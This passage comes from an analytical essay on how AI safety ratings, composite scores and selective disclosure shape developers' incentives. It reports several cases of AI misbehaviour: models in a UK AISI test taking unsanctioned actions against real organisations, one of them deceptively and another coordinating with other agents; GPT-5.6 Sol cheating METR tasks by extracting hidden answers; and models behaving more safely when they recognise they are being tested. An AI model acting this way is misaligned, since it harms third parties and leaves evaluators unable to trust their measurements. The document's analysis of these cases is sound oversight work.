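Andriy Zapechelnyuk's *Optimal Quality Certification* (2020) also models effort, and gives conditions under which a plain pass mark is the best rule a regulator can set. As Saeedi and Shourideh point out, effort in his model determines quality with no element of chance. The example with scores of 60, 80 and 100 shares this feature, which makes a pass mark look better than it would in practice. When tests are noisy, a developer can do the work and fail, or skip it and pass, and both possibilities reduce the reward for effort.

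Whitmeyer (2026), in *Labels*, also recommends grouping the weakest, but for a different reason. In his model, quality is fixed, and people spend resources only to prove how good they are. Certifying everyone's exact quality makes them spend too much. Putting a small group of the weakest into one free default category loses very little information and saves much of this expense. That saving would be a reason for grouping if developers were spending money on safety certificates that made no model safer, but not if they were spending it on the safety work that the public wants.

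### News from outside the rating

A developer's reputation depends on leaks, incidents and departing employees as well as on its own summary. More news from these other sources makes readers better informed, but it can weaken the developer's reason to build a reputation.

Dilmé and Kolb (2026), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, studied this effect in a classic problem where a monopolist faces a series of possible competitors. Fighting a newcomer costs the monopolist money, but competitors stay away if they expect a fight. A few monopolists are tough and always fight. An ordinary one may fight early on so that later competitors will think it is tough. In earlier models, this bluff can keep competitors out for most of a long game, even if tough monopolists are rare. Dilmé and Kolb added a public signal of the monopolist's type in every period. The signal tends to expose an ordinary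 monopolist over time, so a reputation for toughness fades and is less worth the cost of fighting.

In long games, the reputation still keeps competitors out if the cost of a fight is at or below a threshold that depends on the signal. Above that threshold, even an extremely patient monopolist cannot keep them all out. The outcome approaches the full deterrence of the earlier models when the signal reveals almost nothing, and deterrence disappears when it reveals almost everything. Dilmé and Kolb also show that Blackwell's standard does not, in general, rank signals by how well they support deterrence.

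A developer that delays a release to look careful is in a similar position, except that it can change some of the news about itself. In Dilmé and Kolb's model, the news concerns a fixed type, which the monopolist cannot change. A former employee's account of how an AI developer's managers think is news of that kind, but the results of a fresh test of the latest model depend on the developer's recent effort.

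In the bell-curve model with equal variances and δR = 1, the developer's effort is 0.5 when readers see only the exact score. If readers also get an equally noisy outside report on the developer's lasting quality, which current effort cannot affect, they rely less on the score and effort falls to 0.33. If the outside report is instead a second test, as noisy and as responsive to effort as the first, effort rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

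## Averages and composite scores

An aggregate score may average over different hazards, repeated runs of one test, a company's older and newer models, or several of these at once. Whoever calculates it also has to decide what counts as a success.

### Adding up hazards

Suppose a developer gets a separate score for each of ten hazards, and each score is the sum of quality, effort and noise, as in Holmström's model. Readers give each hazard a weight based on how much they care about it. If they see all ten scores, an extra point on one hazard raises their opinion of the developer by β times that hazard's weight. If they see only the total, they cannot tell which hazard an extra point came from, so it raises their opinion by β times the average weight. This is a worked extension of the model, not a published result. It assumes that the ten tests are equally noisy and that quality and noise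 on one hazard are independent of those on the others.

When all hazards matter equally, the average weight equals each hazard's own weight. A developer that publishes only the total then works as hard on every hazard as it would if readers had the full table.

If one hazard, such as help with biological weapons, matters ten times as much as each of the nine others, the average weight is (10 + 9)/10 = 1.9. Leaving out β, which multiplies everything equally, the total cuts the incentive to work on the most serious hazard from 10 to 1.9 and raises it on each of the others from 1 to 1.9. With the same costs as before, the developer does 19 units of safety work, as it would under separate scores, but too little of it goes to the most serious hazard. When each unit is weighted by the importance of its hazard, the work is worth 36 instead of 109, a loss of two-thirds.

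A weighted total fixes this. If a point on the grave hazard counts ten times as much, the incentives return to 10 and 1. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) proves a more general result about employees whose pay depends on their reputation. Their effort stays the same if the market sees its own best estimate in place of the evidence. A composite is therefore harmless if it is the number readers would have worked out themselves. But readers of AI evaluations want different things, so no single total can match the weights they would all choose. A bank buying a coding assistant, for example, would choose very different weights from an official responsible for biosecurity.

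Unequal noise causes a different loss, because a simple total mixes the noisier test's errors with the better test's result. Suppose two equally important hazards each have a quality variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 1 in one test and 4 in the other. With separate scores, the developer chooses effort of 0.5 on the hazard with the better test and 0.2 on the other. With a simple total, it chooses 0.29 on each, so its overall effort falls from 0.70 to 0.57.

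Yildirim cites Arya and Mittendorf (2011), who found that aggregation sometimes improves incentives. This could happen when two tests share an error. For example, if the same AI model grades both, a very good result on the minor hazard may lead readers to suspect a lenient grader and discount the result on the major one. Suppose that the weights are 10 for the major hazard and 1 for the minor one, and that the grader's leniency varies as much as quality does and is the only noise. Separate scores then give an incentive of 6.3 on the major hazard and −2.7 on the minor one, so the developer gains by neglecting the minor hazard. A total gives 1.8 on each, which removes the incentive to neglect the minor hazard but greatly reduces work on the major one.

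An average can hide a weak category. A chatbot that responds safely to 99% of prompts in nine categories and 60% in the tenth has the same average, 95.1%, as one that scores 95.1% in every category. The developer of the uneven chatbot can raise its average to 96% by improving the weak category from 60% to 69% or each of the other nine from 99% to 100%. Anyone who reads only the average will reward the developer equally for either improvement, even if the weak category is the one where unsafe responses could get people killed.

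The discussion so far has assumed that work on one hazard does not make work on another harder or easier. In practice, the same people often do both. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the classic treatment of this problem, shows that when tasks compete for a person's attention, a stronger reward for a task that is easy to measure draws effort away from tasks that are hard to measure.

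For example, suppose a developer values each unit of work on two hazards at 0.5, even without published scores. Doing e₁ units of work on the first and e₂ on the second takes resources worth (e₁² + e₂² + e₁e₂)/2, where the last term means that work on one hazard takes more resources when the team is busy with the other. With no published scores, the developer puts 0.33 units into each. If a score published for the first hazard only raises the value of work on it to 0.75, effort there doubles to 0.67 while effort on the second hazard halves to 0.17. Total safety work increases, which is good if the hazards are similarly serious but bad if the second is much worse. An unweighted total has the same effect, because it over-rewards work on minor hazards, which keeps staff away from the grave one.

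### Many runs of one test

A model can behave differently each time it attempts a task, so testers run the task repeatedly and summarise the runs. In a cybersecurity evaluation described in its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK's AISI tested seven models over 122 runs. In ten runs (8.2%), the model took unsanctioned action on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

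The pooled rate of 8.2% doesn't describe any of the seven models well. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs combined. The pooled rate therefore depends heavily on how often the institute ran each model. Weighting the seven models equally would have given an average of 3.4%. AISI published the results for each model, so readers can calculate these rates themselves.

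Even for a single model, evaluators can summarise the runs in several ways. The mean rate suits harms that add up, such as wrong answers to customers, but it counts a mild lapse and a serious one equally. In the most serious sequence that AISI found, an agent kept up a deceptive effort against a real project until a human reviewer stopped it. Reporting the worst case would put that sequence first. But the worst case can only get worse as testing continues, so a developer that knows readers will judge it on its worst run has a reason to stop testing early. OpenAI's StrongReject measure, which counts only the most effective jailbreaks, is a compromise between the mean and the worst case.

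Another option is to report the chance of at least one failure in k attempts. This suits cases where one failure is enough to cause the harm, or where an attacker can keep trying. If a model fails at rate p and the attempts are independent, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Two of the failure rates in the table below come from another set of tests by the UK institute. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra took a serious, unrequested action against targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. The other two rates are invented to show what happens when failures are rare.

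| Failure rate per run | At least once in 10 | At least once in 100 | At least once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.2% (GPT-6 Astra) | 96.8% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 6.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 47.8% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The number of attempts determines which models a reader can tell apart. Astra and Sol are far apart over ten attempts but look the same over 100, as two models do on a saturated test. For the rare failures, more attempts make the difference visible. Both mean rates round to zero, but over 1,000 attempts one model is very likely to fail at least once and the other is not.

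The choice of k also affects how much credit a developer gets for improving its model. Cutting the failure rate by one percentage point lowers the ten-attempt figure by about six points for Sol but by only half a point for Astra, although it prevents the same number of failures. A developer with a bad model would get almost no credit for its first improvements. The mean rate falls by one point for both models, so it makes sense to publish it alongside the chance of at least one failure.

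The formula would be wrong for the incident with 122 runs, because those runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The nine runs with unsanctioned action are therefore weaker evidence about Mythos 5 than nine independent runs would be. AISI also gave the models internet access, had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off, and misconfigured the task in some runs so that it seemed impossible to solve within the rules. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

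Averaging across tests can hide the fact that they rank models differently. For the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. On the UK institute's test, Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's. The tests differ in their tasks and conditions, so both results may be right. Averaging them would give about 27% for Sol and 15% for Astra. Someone who saw only those two numbers would think that Astra oversteps roughly half as often, and would not know that it did worse than Sol on one of the tests.

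### Deciding what counts as a success

Evaluators have to score runs before they can average them. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as doing better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task rules out. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

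The estimate depends almost entirely on what happens to those attempts:

| How the cheating attempts count | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure seems fair because the model has not done the task it was set. Counting it as a success shows what the model can get past a grader, which matters to anyone relying on automatic grading. Discarding such attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, even though it looks neutral. The interval therefore stretches to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

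The scoring rule also determines how Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* (2026) points out that an estimate of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating as success makes the estimate about 24 times as high. A developer that chose the rule after seeing the results could make its model look unusually able or ordinary without falsifying anything.

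A single horizon also mixes ability with honesty, which can lead readers to judge an improvement harshly. Under the standard method, if a developer trains its model not to cheat and the model then solves some of the same tasks properly, its measured horizon rises. A customer who wants a capable model will be pleased, but a reader who takes a long horizon as a sign of danger will think worse of a developer that has made its model more honest. Publishing the cheating rate next to the horizon would prevent this confusion. METR believes that the wording of the instructions and the prompts in its testing software also affect how often models cheat, so the results may still depend on those choices.

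METR still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this judgement on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and readers can see that it did not rely on the 11.3-hour figure. If METR had published only that figure, readers would probably have assumed that the judgement was based on it.

### Old results and new ones

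A rating of a developer can cover its latest model or its record over several years. Averaging over time reduces the effect of luck, but it also delays the reward for improvement.

Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, its lasting quality does not change, and quality and noise have equal variance. Readers rely on one published figure, either the latest score or the average of the last four. They trust the average more, so β is 0.8 for the average and 0.5 for a single score. One more unit of effort raises the latest score by a full unit, but only until the next release, so the developer gains 0.5. The same effort raises the four-release average by a quarter of a unit for four releases in a row, so the developer gains 0.2 each time.

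A patient developer, which values later releases as much as the current one, gains 0.8 from the average. An impatient developer, which halves the value of each successive release, gains 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025, or 0.375. The average therefore gives the patient developer a stronger incentive than the latest score would, and the impatient developer a weaker one. AI companies are closer to the impatient case if they believe that the next year or two will decide the race.

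Hörner and Lambert (2021), in *Motivational Ratings*, worked out which rating produces the most effort when performance unfolds over time. The best rating is linear, meaning a weighted sum of past results. It is the sum of two processes, so its current value is not enough to predict how it will develop. This makes it more complicated than an average whose weights simply fade with age, which a rater can update using only the current rating and the newest result.

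Hörner and Lambert also found that working harder today may lower some, but not all, future ratings. In a weighted sum, this can happen only if some past results have a negative weight. A strong old result then raises the benchmark for later ones, so the developer can't rely on past success.

Their result gives no specific weights for AI developers. Saeedi and Shourideh note that their model assumes performance varies through small, continual shocks, and that nobody yet knows how large, sudden ones would change the best rating. Safety records at AI companies include large, sudden shocks, such as a serious incident during testing. Motivating the developer also conflicts with informing the user. Someone about to use the newest model needs to know how that model did, and averaging its result with those of three good predecessors could hide a bad one. A developer can serve both purposes by publishing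 the latest result together with the earlier ones.

### Ratings of whole companies

Some outside groups rate developers rather than models, and they have to combine practices that have no common unit, such as testing for biological risk and protecting whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded seven companies on 33 indicators in six domains. Six reviewers gave each company a grade from A to F in every domain, and the institute averaged their grades. Its results for three companies in July 2025 show how much the weights can matter:

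| Domain | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C− | F | D |
| Current harms | C+ | D+ | D+ |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Existential safety | D− | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | C− | D− |
| Information sharing | B | C+ | D |
| Overall grade and score | C− (1.76) | D (1.23) | D (1.06) |

xAI finished ahead of Meta overall but got an F for risk assessment, which covers whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophic misuse might count that domain three times. On the index's own number for each letter, Meta would then come out slightly ahead, at 0.91 to xAI's 0.83. Neither company would have done anything differently.

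Google DeepMind's grade was at least as good as Meta's in every domain, so no set of weights could put Meta clearly ahead, but the size of the gap depends on the weights. Their overall scores were 0.70 points apart, while they had the same grade on safety frameworks, the published policies that describe how a company will manage severe risks. A rating based only on frameworks could rank them equally, or put Meta ahead because of a difference too small to change the letter grade, without contradicting the index.

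Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) produced a rating of this narrower kind in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, the non-profit that also carried out the framework analysis for the index. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. They contrast their rating with the index and with AI Lab Watch, another set of ratings, both of which cover many practices beyond frameworks. A company with excellent policies and poor testing could score well on their rating and badly on the other two. They warn that documented commitments may not reflect what a company does.

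The low totals also hide how unevenly good practice is spread across companies. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, compared with 34% for Anthropic, the top scorer. Even Anthropic could therefore learn a good deal from lower-ranked companies, but the ranking alone doesn't show which companies do better on which criteria.

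Both groups publish more than a total. Stelling and colleagues give a score, quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can substitute their own weights. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and domain grades but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Confidentiality probably makes it easier for reviewers to be frank, but it also hides disagreement, because six Cs have the same average as three As and three Fs.

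Composite ratings also create the problem that Holmström and Milgrom described, because some points take much less effort to earn than others. The Future of Life Institute listed ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". It advised Meta to publish its full whistleblowing policy and to invest significantly more in technical safety research, especially in safeguards that people cannot strip out of models they download. Publishing a policy is worthwhile and takes little time, whereas the research could take years. A company that wanted a better grade soon would publish the policy first and might not go on to do the research.

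### When scores rise and safety does not

Averages and composites are as vulnerable as grades to training that raises scores without improving safety. Suppose a unit of real safety work and a unit of training on test-like situations each raise a score by one point, but the training costs a quarter as much. The developer will do four units of the training for every unit of real work. A coarser grade or vaguer total would weaken the incentive for both, but the ratio would still be four to one.

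Holmström and Milgrom proposed weakening rewards that distort effort. Saeedi and Shourideh point out that a rating body cannot weaken the reward evenly, because the market sets it. The rating body can only group the scores that reflect window dressing most. In one of their examples, luck multiplies the results of real work, while window dressing adds the same amount regardless of luck, so a higher score is relatively better evidence of real work. Nobody has shown that AI safety tests have this property.

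Publishing the score for each test gives readers some protection against misleading averages. If a developer trains its model for one well-known test, that score may rise by 30 points while scores on similar tests stay the same. In an average of ten tests, this looks the same as a real improvement of three points on each. Readers who have all ten scores can notice the odd jump. They can also find a dangerous weakness that the average hid, or weight the tests themselves.

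But each number in a breakdown is based on less data. For Mythos 5's nine runs out of 43, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 35%, even if the runs are independent. More numbers also mean more false alarms. If a safe model has a 5% chance of looking bad in any one category, it has a 64% chance of looking bad in at least one of 20 independent categories. Readers who focus on the worst figure in a long table will sometimes blame a developer for bad luck, so each figure needs its margin of error.

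A breakdown doesn't help if the model behaves better on every test because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in models that are now old. They gave the models harmful requests from a public set, framed with a role-play trick, and varied what the models were told about the situation. With ordinary instructions, a large Mistral model responded safely to 3% of the requests. When told that it was undergoing a formal safety evaluation, with the consequences explained, it responded safely to 78%. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 55% to 100%, while the smallest model's barely changed.

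Those models had been told about the test, but other models worked it out without being told. Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, recognised an evaluation in 16% more cases than other models. Giving a model a simple memory of past interactions made recognition 2.3 times as likely and raised its safety score by 19%. The researchers do not claim that the models were always strategic. A model may have learned from its training data that people behave better when watched.

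Recognition does damage because readers don't know how much it raises each model's scores. If it raised every developer's scores by the same known amount, they could subtract it. If ten tests measure one underlying quality, each with independent noise as large as the variation in quality, averaging them raises β from 0.5 to 0.91, because the errors mostly cancel out. If recognition also inflates all ten scores together, by an amount that varies between developers as much as quality does, β for the average drops to 0.48, slightly below the 0.5 for a single test that models cannot recognise. Listing the ten scores separately does not help, because each developer's scores all contain the same inflation.

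This makes recent improvements hard to interpret. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. With that many tasks, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still reflect the models recognising that they were being tested. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that awareness of being evaluated limits what its alignment results can show.

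METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks evaluators cannot check for this with ordinary testing before release and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

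## What developers leave out of their own summaries

OpenAI reported the misbehaviour it noticed in GPT-5.6 Sol, but a developer can notice a problem and not report it. Selective reporting means publishing some results and omitting others based on how they turned out, and it can mislead readers even if every published number is correct.

### Why silence should look bad

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) argue that selective reporting should defeat itself. Their argument concerns sellers who know the quality of their goods, but it applies equally to developers that know their safety scores.

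Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If nobody published, readers would value every developer at the average, 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. The developers who stayed silent would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. The average of the rest would fall to 12.5, then to 6.25, until only a developer with a score of zero had nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. It would preserve the full reputational incentive without a rule requiring developers to publish.

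Unravelling requires that developers cannot lie about their results. If they could, a developer with a score of 10 would claim 90, and readers would learn nothing from a high score. AI developers are only partly constrained in this way. Anyone can run a public benchmark on a released model and compare the result with the developer's figure, but few outsiders could repeat a biological weapons trial with human participants.

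Publishing must also carry no penalty for the developer. Printing a table costs almost nothing, but publishing it may have expensive consequences. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, suggest that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits from people its model harms, whereas capability results help to sell the model. If publishing hurts a developer as much as losing 10 points of reputation would, developers scoring below 20 stay silent and readers value them at 10. A developer scoring exactly 20 would end up with 10 whether it published or not.

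A cost does not always prevent unravelling. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that every firm may still publish if extremely bad outcomes are common enough, because a silent firm would be grouped with those that had such outcomes. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), by the same economists, shows that full disclosure can survive a small cost when readers interpret reports with some error, because a weak firm that publishes might be mistaken for a stronger one. Costs may also differ between firms in ways outsiders cannot see. A firm with a low cost will then publish results that another would hide, which may help explain why OpenAI volunteered that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

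The premise that readers know a result exists is the one that fails most clearly in AI. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* complained that the Chinese developer wasn't transparent about whether it had done any safety testing. If a company may not have run a test, its silence doesn't necessarily mean it got a bad result.

### Hiding among the untested

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows that when some firms have nothing to disclose and cannot prove it, a firm with bad news can pretend to be one of them.

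Take the same evenly spread scores, and suppose that a share q of developers never ran the test, for reasons unrelated to how safe their models are. Let τ (tau) be the score below which a tested developer stays silent. Untested developers have an average quality of 50, and tested developers that stay silent have an average score of τ/2. Readers cannot tell them apart, so they value every silent developer at the average of the whole mixture:

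[50q + (τ/2)(1 − q)(τ/100)] / [q + (1 − q)(τ/100)]

A developer that scores exactly τ gets τ if it publishes. It is indifferent between publishing and silence when the mixture's average is also τ. Solving for τ gives

τ = 100√q / (1 + √q)

If 30% of developers have no result, the threshold τ is 35.4. Developers that score below this stay silent, and readers judge them as if they had scored 35.4. If only 10% have no result, τ is 24.0.

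| Developers with no result | Score below which the rest stay silent | Developers that hide a result | Developers that publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 21% | 29% |
| 30% | 35 | 25% | 45% |
| 10% | 24 | 22% | 68% |
| 1% | 9 | 9% | 90% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 100% |

With 30% of developers untested, readers in this model know that nearly half of the silent developers are hiding a poor score, but not which ones. A developer that improved its model's score from 10 to 30 would have the same reputation before and after, so silence removes the reward for safety work among the least safe models. In effect, voluntary silence produces a rating that groups the worst results together and shows the good ones exactly. In Saeedi and Shourideh's theory, such a rating is better for risky research, but the opposite is better for work that prevents rare failures, such as much of the work on safeguards.

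The cut-off also depends on the other premises. If publishing costs the equivalent of 10 points, the cut-off in the 30% case rises from 35 to 46, according to an equation from Bertomeu and colleagues that combines the two problems. Dye also assumes that untested developers are average, which is generous because companies that skip safety tests are probably less careful in general. If untested developers averaged 25, silence would look worse and the cut-off would fall to about 20.

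Suppose every developer had to say truthfully whether it had run the test. Developers with poor results could no longer pass as untested. Readers would know which developers had scores, the original argument would apply to those developers, and all but the ones with the worst scores would publish. Requiring developers to say whether they ran a test would therefore reveal much of what publishing the scores would. This information is also much less sensitive than the scores, since knowing that a company ran a biology test doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

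### How often results are missing

In October 2026 The Indian Express reported on a count by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them (3.6%). Nine models (1.1%) had such results available at or before launch.

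Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) adds that the set contained 741 product models and 116 research models. For each one, the researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive finding on harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They did not count general statements that a developer had trained or evaluated a model for safety, and they did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions.

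That last rule makes the percentage hard to interpret. A developer that tested its main model thoroughly and released it in ten sizes would get credit for one release in ten. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages because they name sizes and versions differently. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities covering cybersecurity, biology and loss of control, a finding that does not depend on how many variants a company releases. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. The leading ones publish safety reports for some major launches, but the gap between the two countries can't be measured without a count of the American developers' minor releases.

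Dye's model does not easily explain why so few results are published. Its cut-off for publishing is always below the average score, so if scores are evenly spread, at least half of the developers that have a result publish it. If only 3.6% of releases come with a published result, the model implies that at most about 7% were tested. This could be true of minor versions, but there are signs of more testing than the public sees. According to Arab 48, DeepSeek says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part. Many developers probably have results, don't publish them, and lose little by it. Unravelling happens only if readers hold silence against a company, and the customers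 of these nine companies may not be doing so.

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could dispute the results before publication. Twelve of the 13 tested their model's capabilities before release and published the results on release. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) did the same for risks. Three published evaluations of how well their safeguards worked, and only IBM released a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce.

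The difference between twelve and four is informative because the companies and launches are the same. A developer that can publish capability scores on launch day has the staff and the web page to publish safety scores too. So the eight companies that published only capability results either had not tested for risks in time or preferred not to show what they had found. Outsiders cannot tell which, and Dye's model describes this uncertainty.

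The average score on Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. This overstates any decline in openness, because the team added 55 indicators and made some old ones stricter. The project's page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), presents the December 2025 edition as the current one, so that edition's figures describe models that developers have since replaced several times.

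The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first on risk assessment because of its broad set of evaluations and its varied work with outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades overall. In the previous edition, from December 2025, the institute found major gaps in what xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud disclosed about their risk assessments.

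The December edition also criticised one of its three top-rated companies because its latest risk assessment lacked a human uplift trial, in which some people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others attempt it without. The institute could call this a deterioration only because the company's earlier assessment was fuller. It could not have made the same criticism of a company that had never run an uplift trial.

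### Results with and without safeguards

A developer can also publish one result and omit another that would put it in context. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that readers need a model's results from both before and after safeguards are added. They define the pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing, so that its score reflects what it can do. Readers can use that version's results to estimate the harm possible if someone gets around the safeguards or steals the model, and the finished product's results to judge whether the safeguards work.

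*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) illustrates this with figures for four models that are now old. It first measures what each model knew about dangerous chemistry, using questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. It then rewrites the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make and records how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
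|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

o1 looks the same as GPT-4o on knowledge and the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro on compliance, so a reader needs both columns to see that GPT-4o was the model that combined a lot of dangerous knowledge with a willingness to share it. The exercise was a demonstration rather than a safety assessment, because the researchers had no access to true pre-mitigation models and used the chemistry questions as a substitute.

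Publishing both results also makes safety effort easier to see. A low rate of harmful answers may come from good safeguards or from a model that knows too little to be dangerous. The difference between the two versions' results depends mainly on the safeguards, and readers need both results to calculate it.

When Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports, only OpenAI's card for o1 compared the model before and after safety mitigations in detail. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without stating how often they still refused, and did not report results for the finished models. Google reported only on the finished Gemini 1.5. It noted that the model refused more often than its predecessors but gave no rates, so a low score for dangerous capability could have meant either that the model did not know the answer or that it refused to give it. Google also let customers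 fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data. Because fine-tuning can remove safeguards, the missing pre-mitigation results were arguably more important than the ones Google published.

Practice has since improved at some of these companies. By the time of Claude 4, Wan and colleagues counted Anthropic among the three developers that evaluated their safeguards and disclosed the results, and Anthropic's 2026 system cards specify which version each test used. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation when it released R1, but it has since published at least one unflattering number. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* found a jailbreak rate deep in DeepSeek's technical papers that was up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said a "risk control system" had resolved the problem. Lingua Sinica's own tests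 on DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably running, did not reassure it.

### Choosing the version, the wording and the run

The tested model may differ from the released one in more than its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that for one company's model, the UK's AISI worked with "an early snapshot" and Apollo Research with a "pre-deployment snapshot". Testers get early versions because they would have no time to finish before launch if they waited for the final one. But the developer may go on training the model or change its safeguards, and the published result then describes a model that no customer uses. After OpenAI updated the safeguards on GPT-5.5, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* could say only that they "may in fact be robust to jailbreaks". Later changes can make a model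 safer or less safe, and readers cannot tell which unless the developer says what it changed.

A developer can report a result so vaguely that readers can't tell what was found. Bowen and colleagues point out that Meta's entire public finding on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons for Llama 3.1 was that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious actors could do. Meta did not say how it had tested, whether the safeguards were on, or how large an uplift would count as meaningful.

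The word "detected" is also a problem, because what a trial detects depends on its size. Suppose that 20% of people complete a dangerous task without the model and 40% complete it with the model's help. A trial with 20 people in each group would fail to find a statistically significant difference about seven times in ten. A trial with 200 people in each group would almost never miss it. Meta's sentence could be true after either trial, but a developer that tested less would be more likely to be able to write it, so publishing statements of this kind can reward developers for putting less effort into safety.

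A developer can also run a test several times and publish the best result. If five runs are equally noisy and have the same true average, the best will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above it. In the reputation model with equal variances, readers who believed they were seeing a single run would raise their opinion of the developer by 0.58. The 0.5 units of safety work that the developer would otherwise choose raise it by only 0.25. Four extra runs usually cost much less than making a model safer, so developers have a clear incentive to do this.

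If readers knew that there had been five runs, they could subtract the 1.16 that choosing the best one adds on average. The best of five also varies less than a single run, with a standard deviation of 0.67 instead of 1. But when readers don't know the number of runs, a developer that ran the test once looks worse than an equally safe rival that ran it five times and reported the best score. The Transparency Index's 100 indicators do not include the number of runs, so a developer could hide it without losing a point. The same arithmetic applies to a developer that tries five similar benchmarks, or five ways of grading one, and reports the most flattering result.

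### When a duty to publish discourages testing

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite's *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) identified a serious objection to mandatory disclosure, the obvious remedy for developers' selective reporting. A seller that has to publish every result can avoid bad news by not testing. Buyers will believe it when it says it has no result, because the rule forbids it to hide one.

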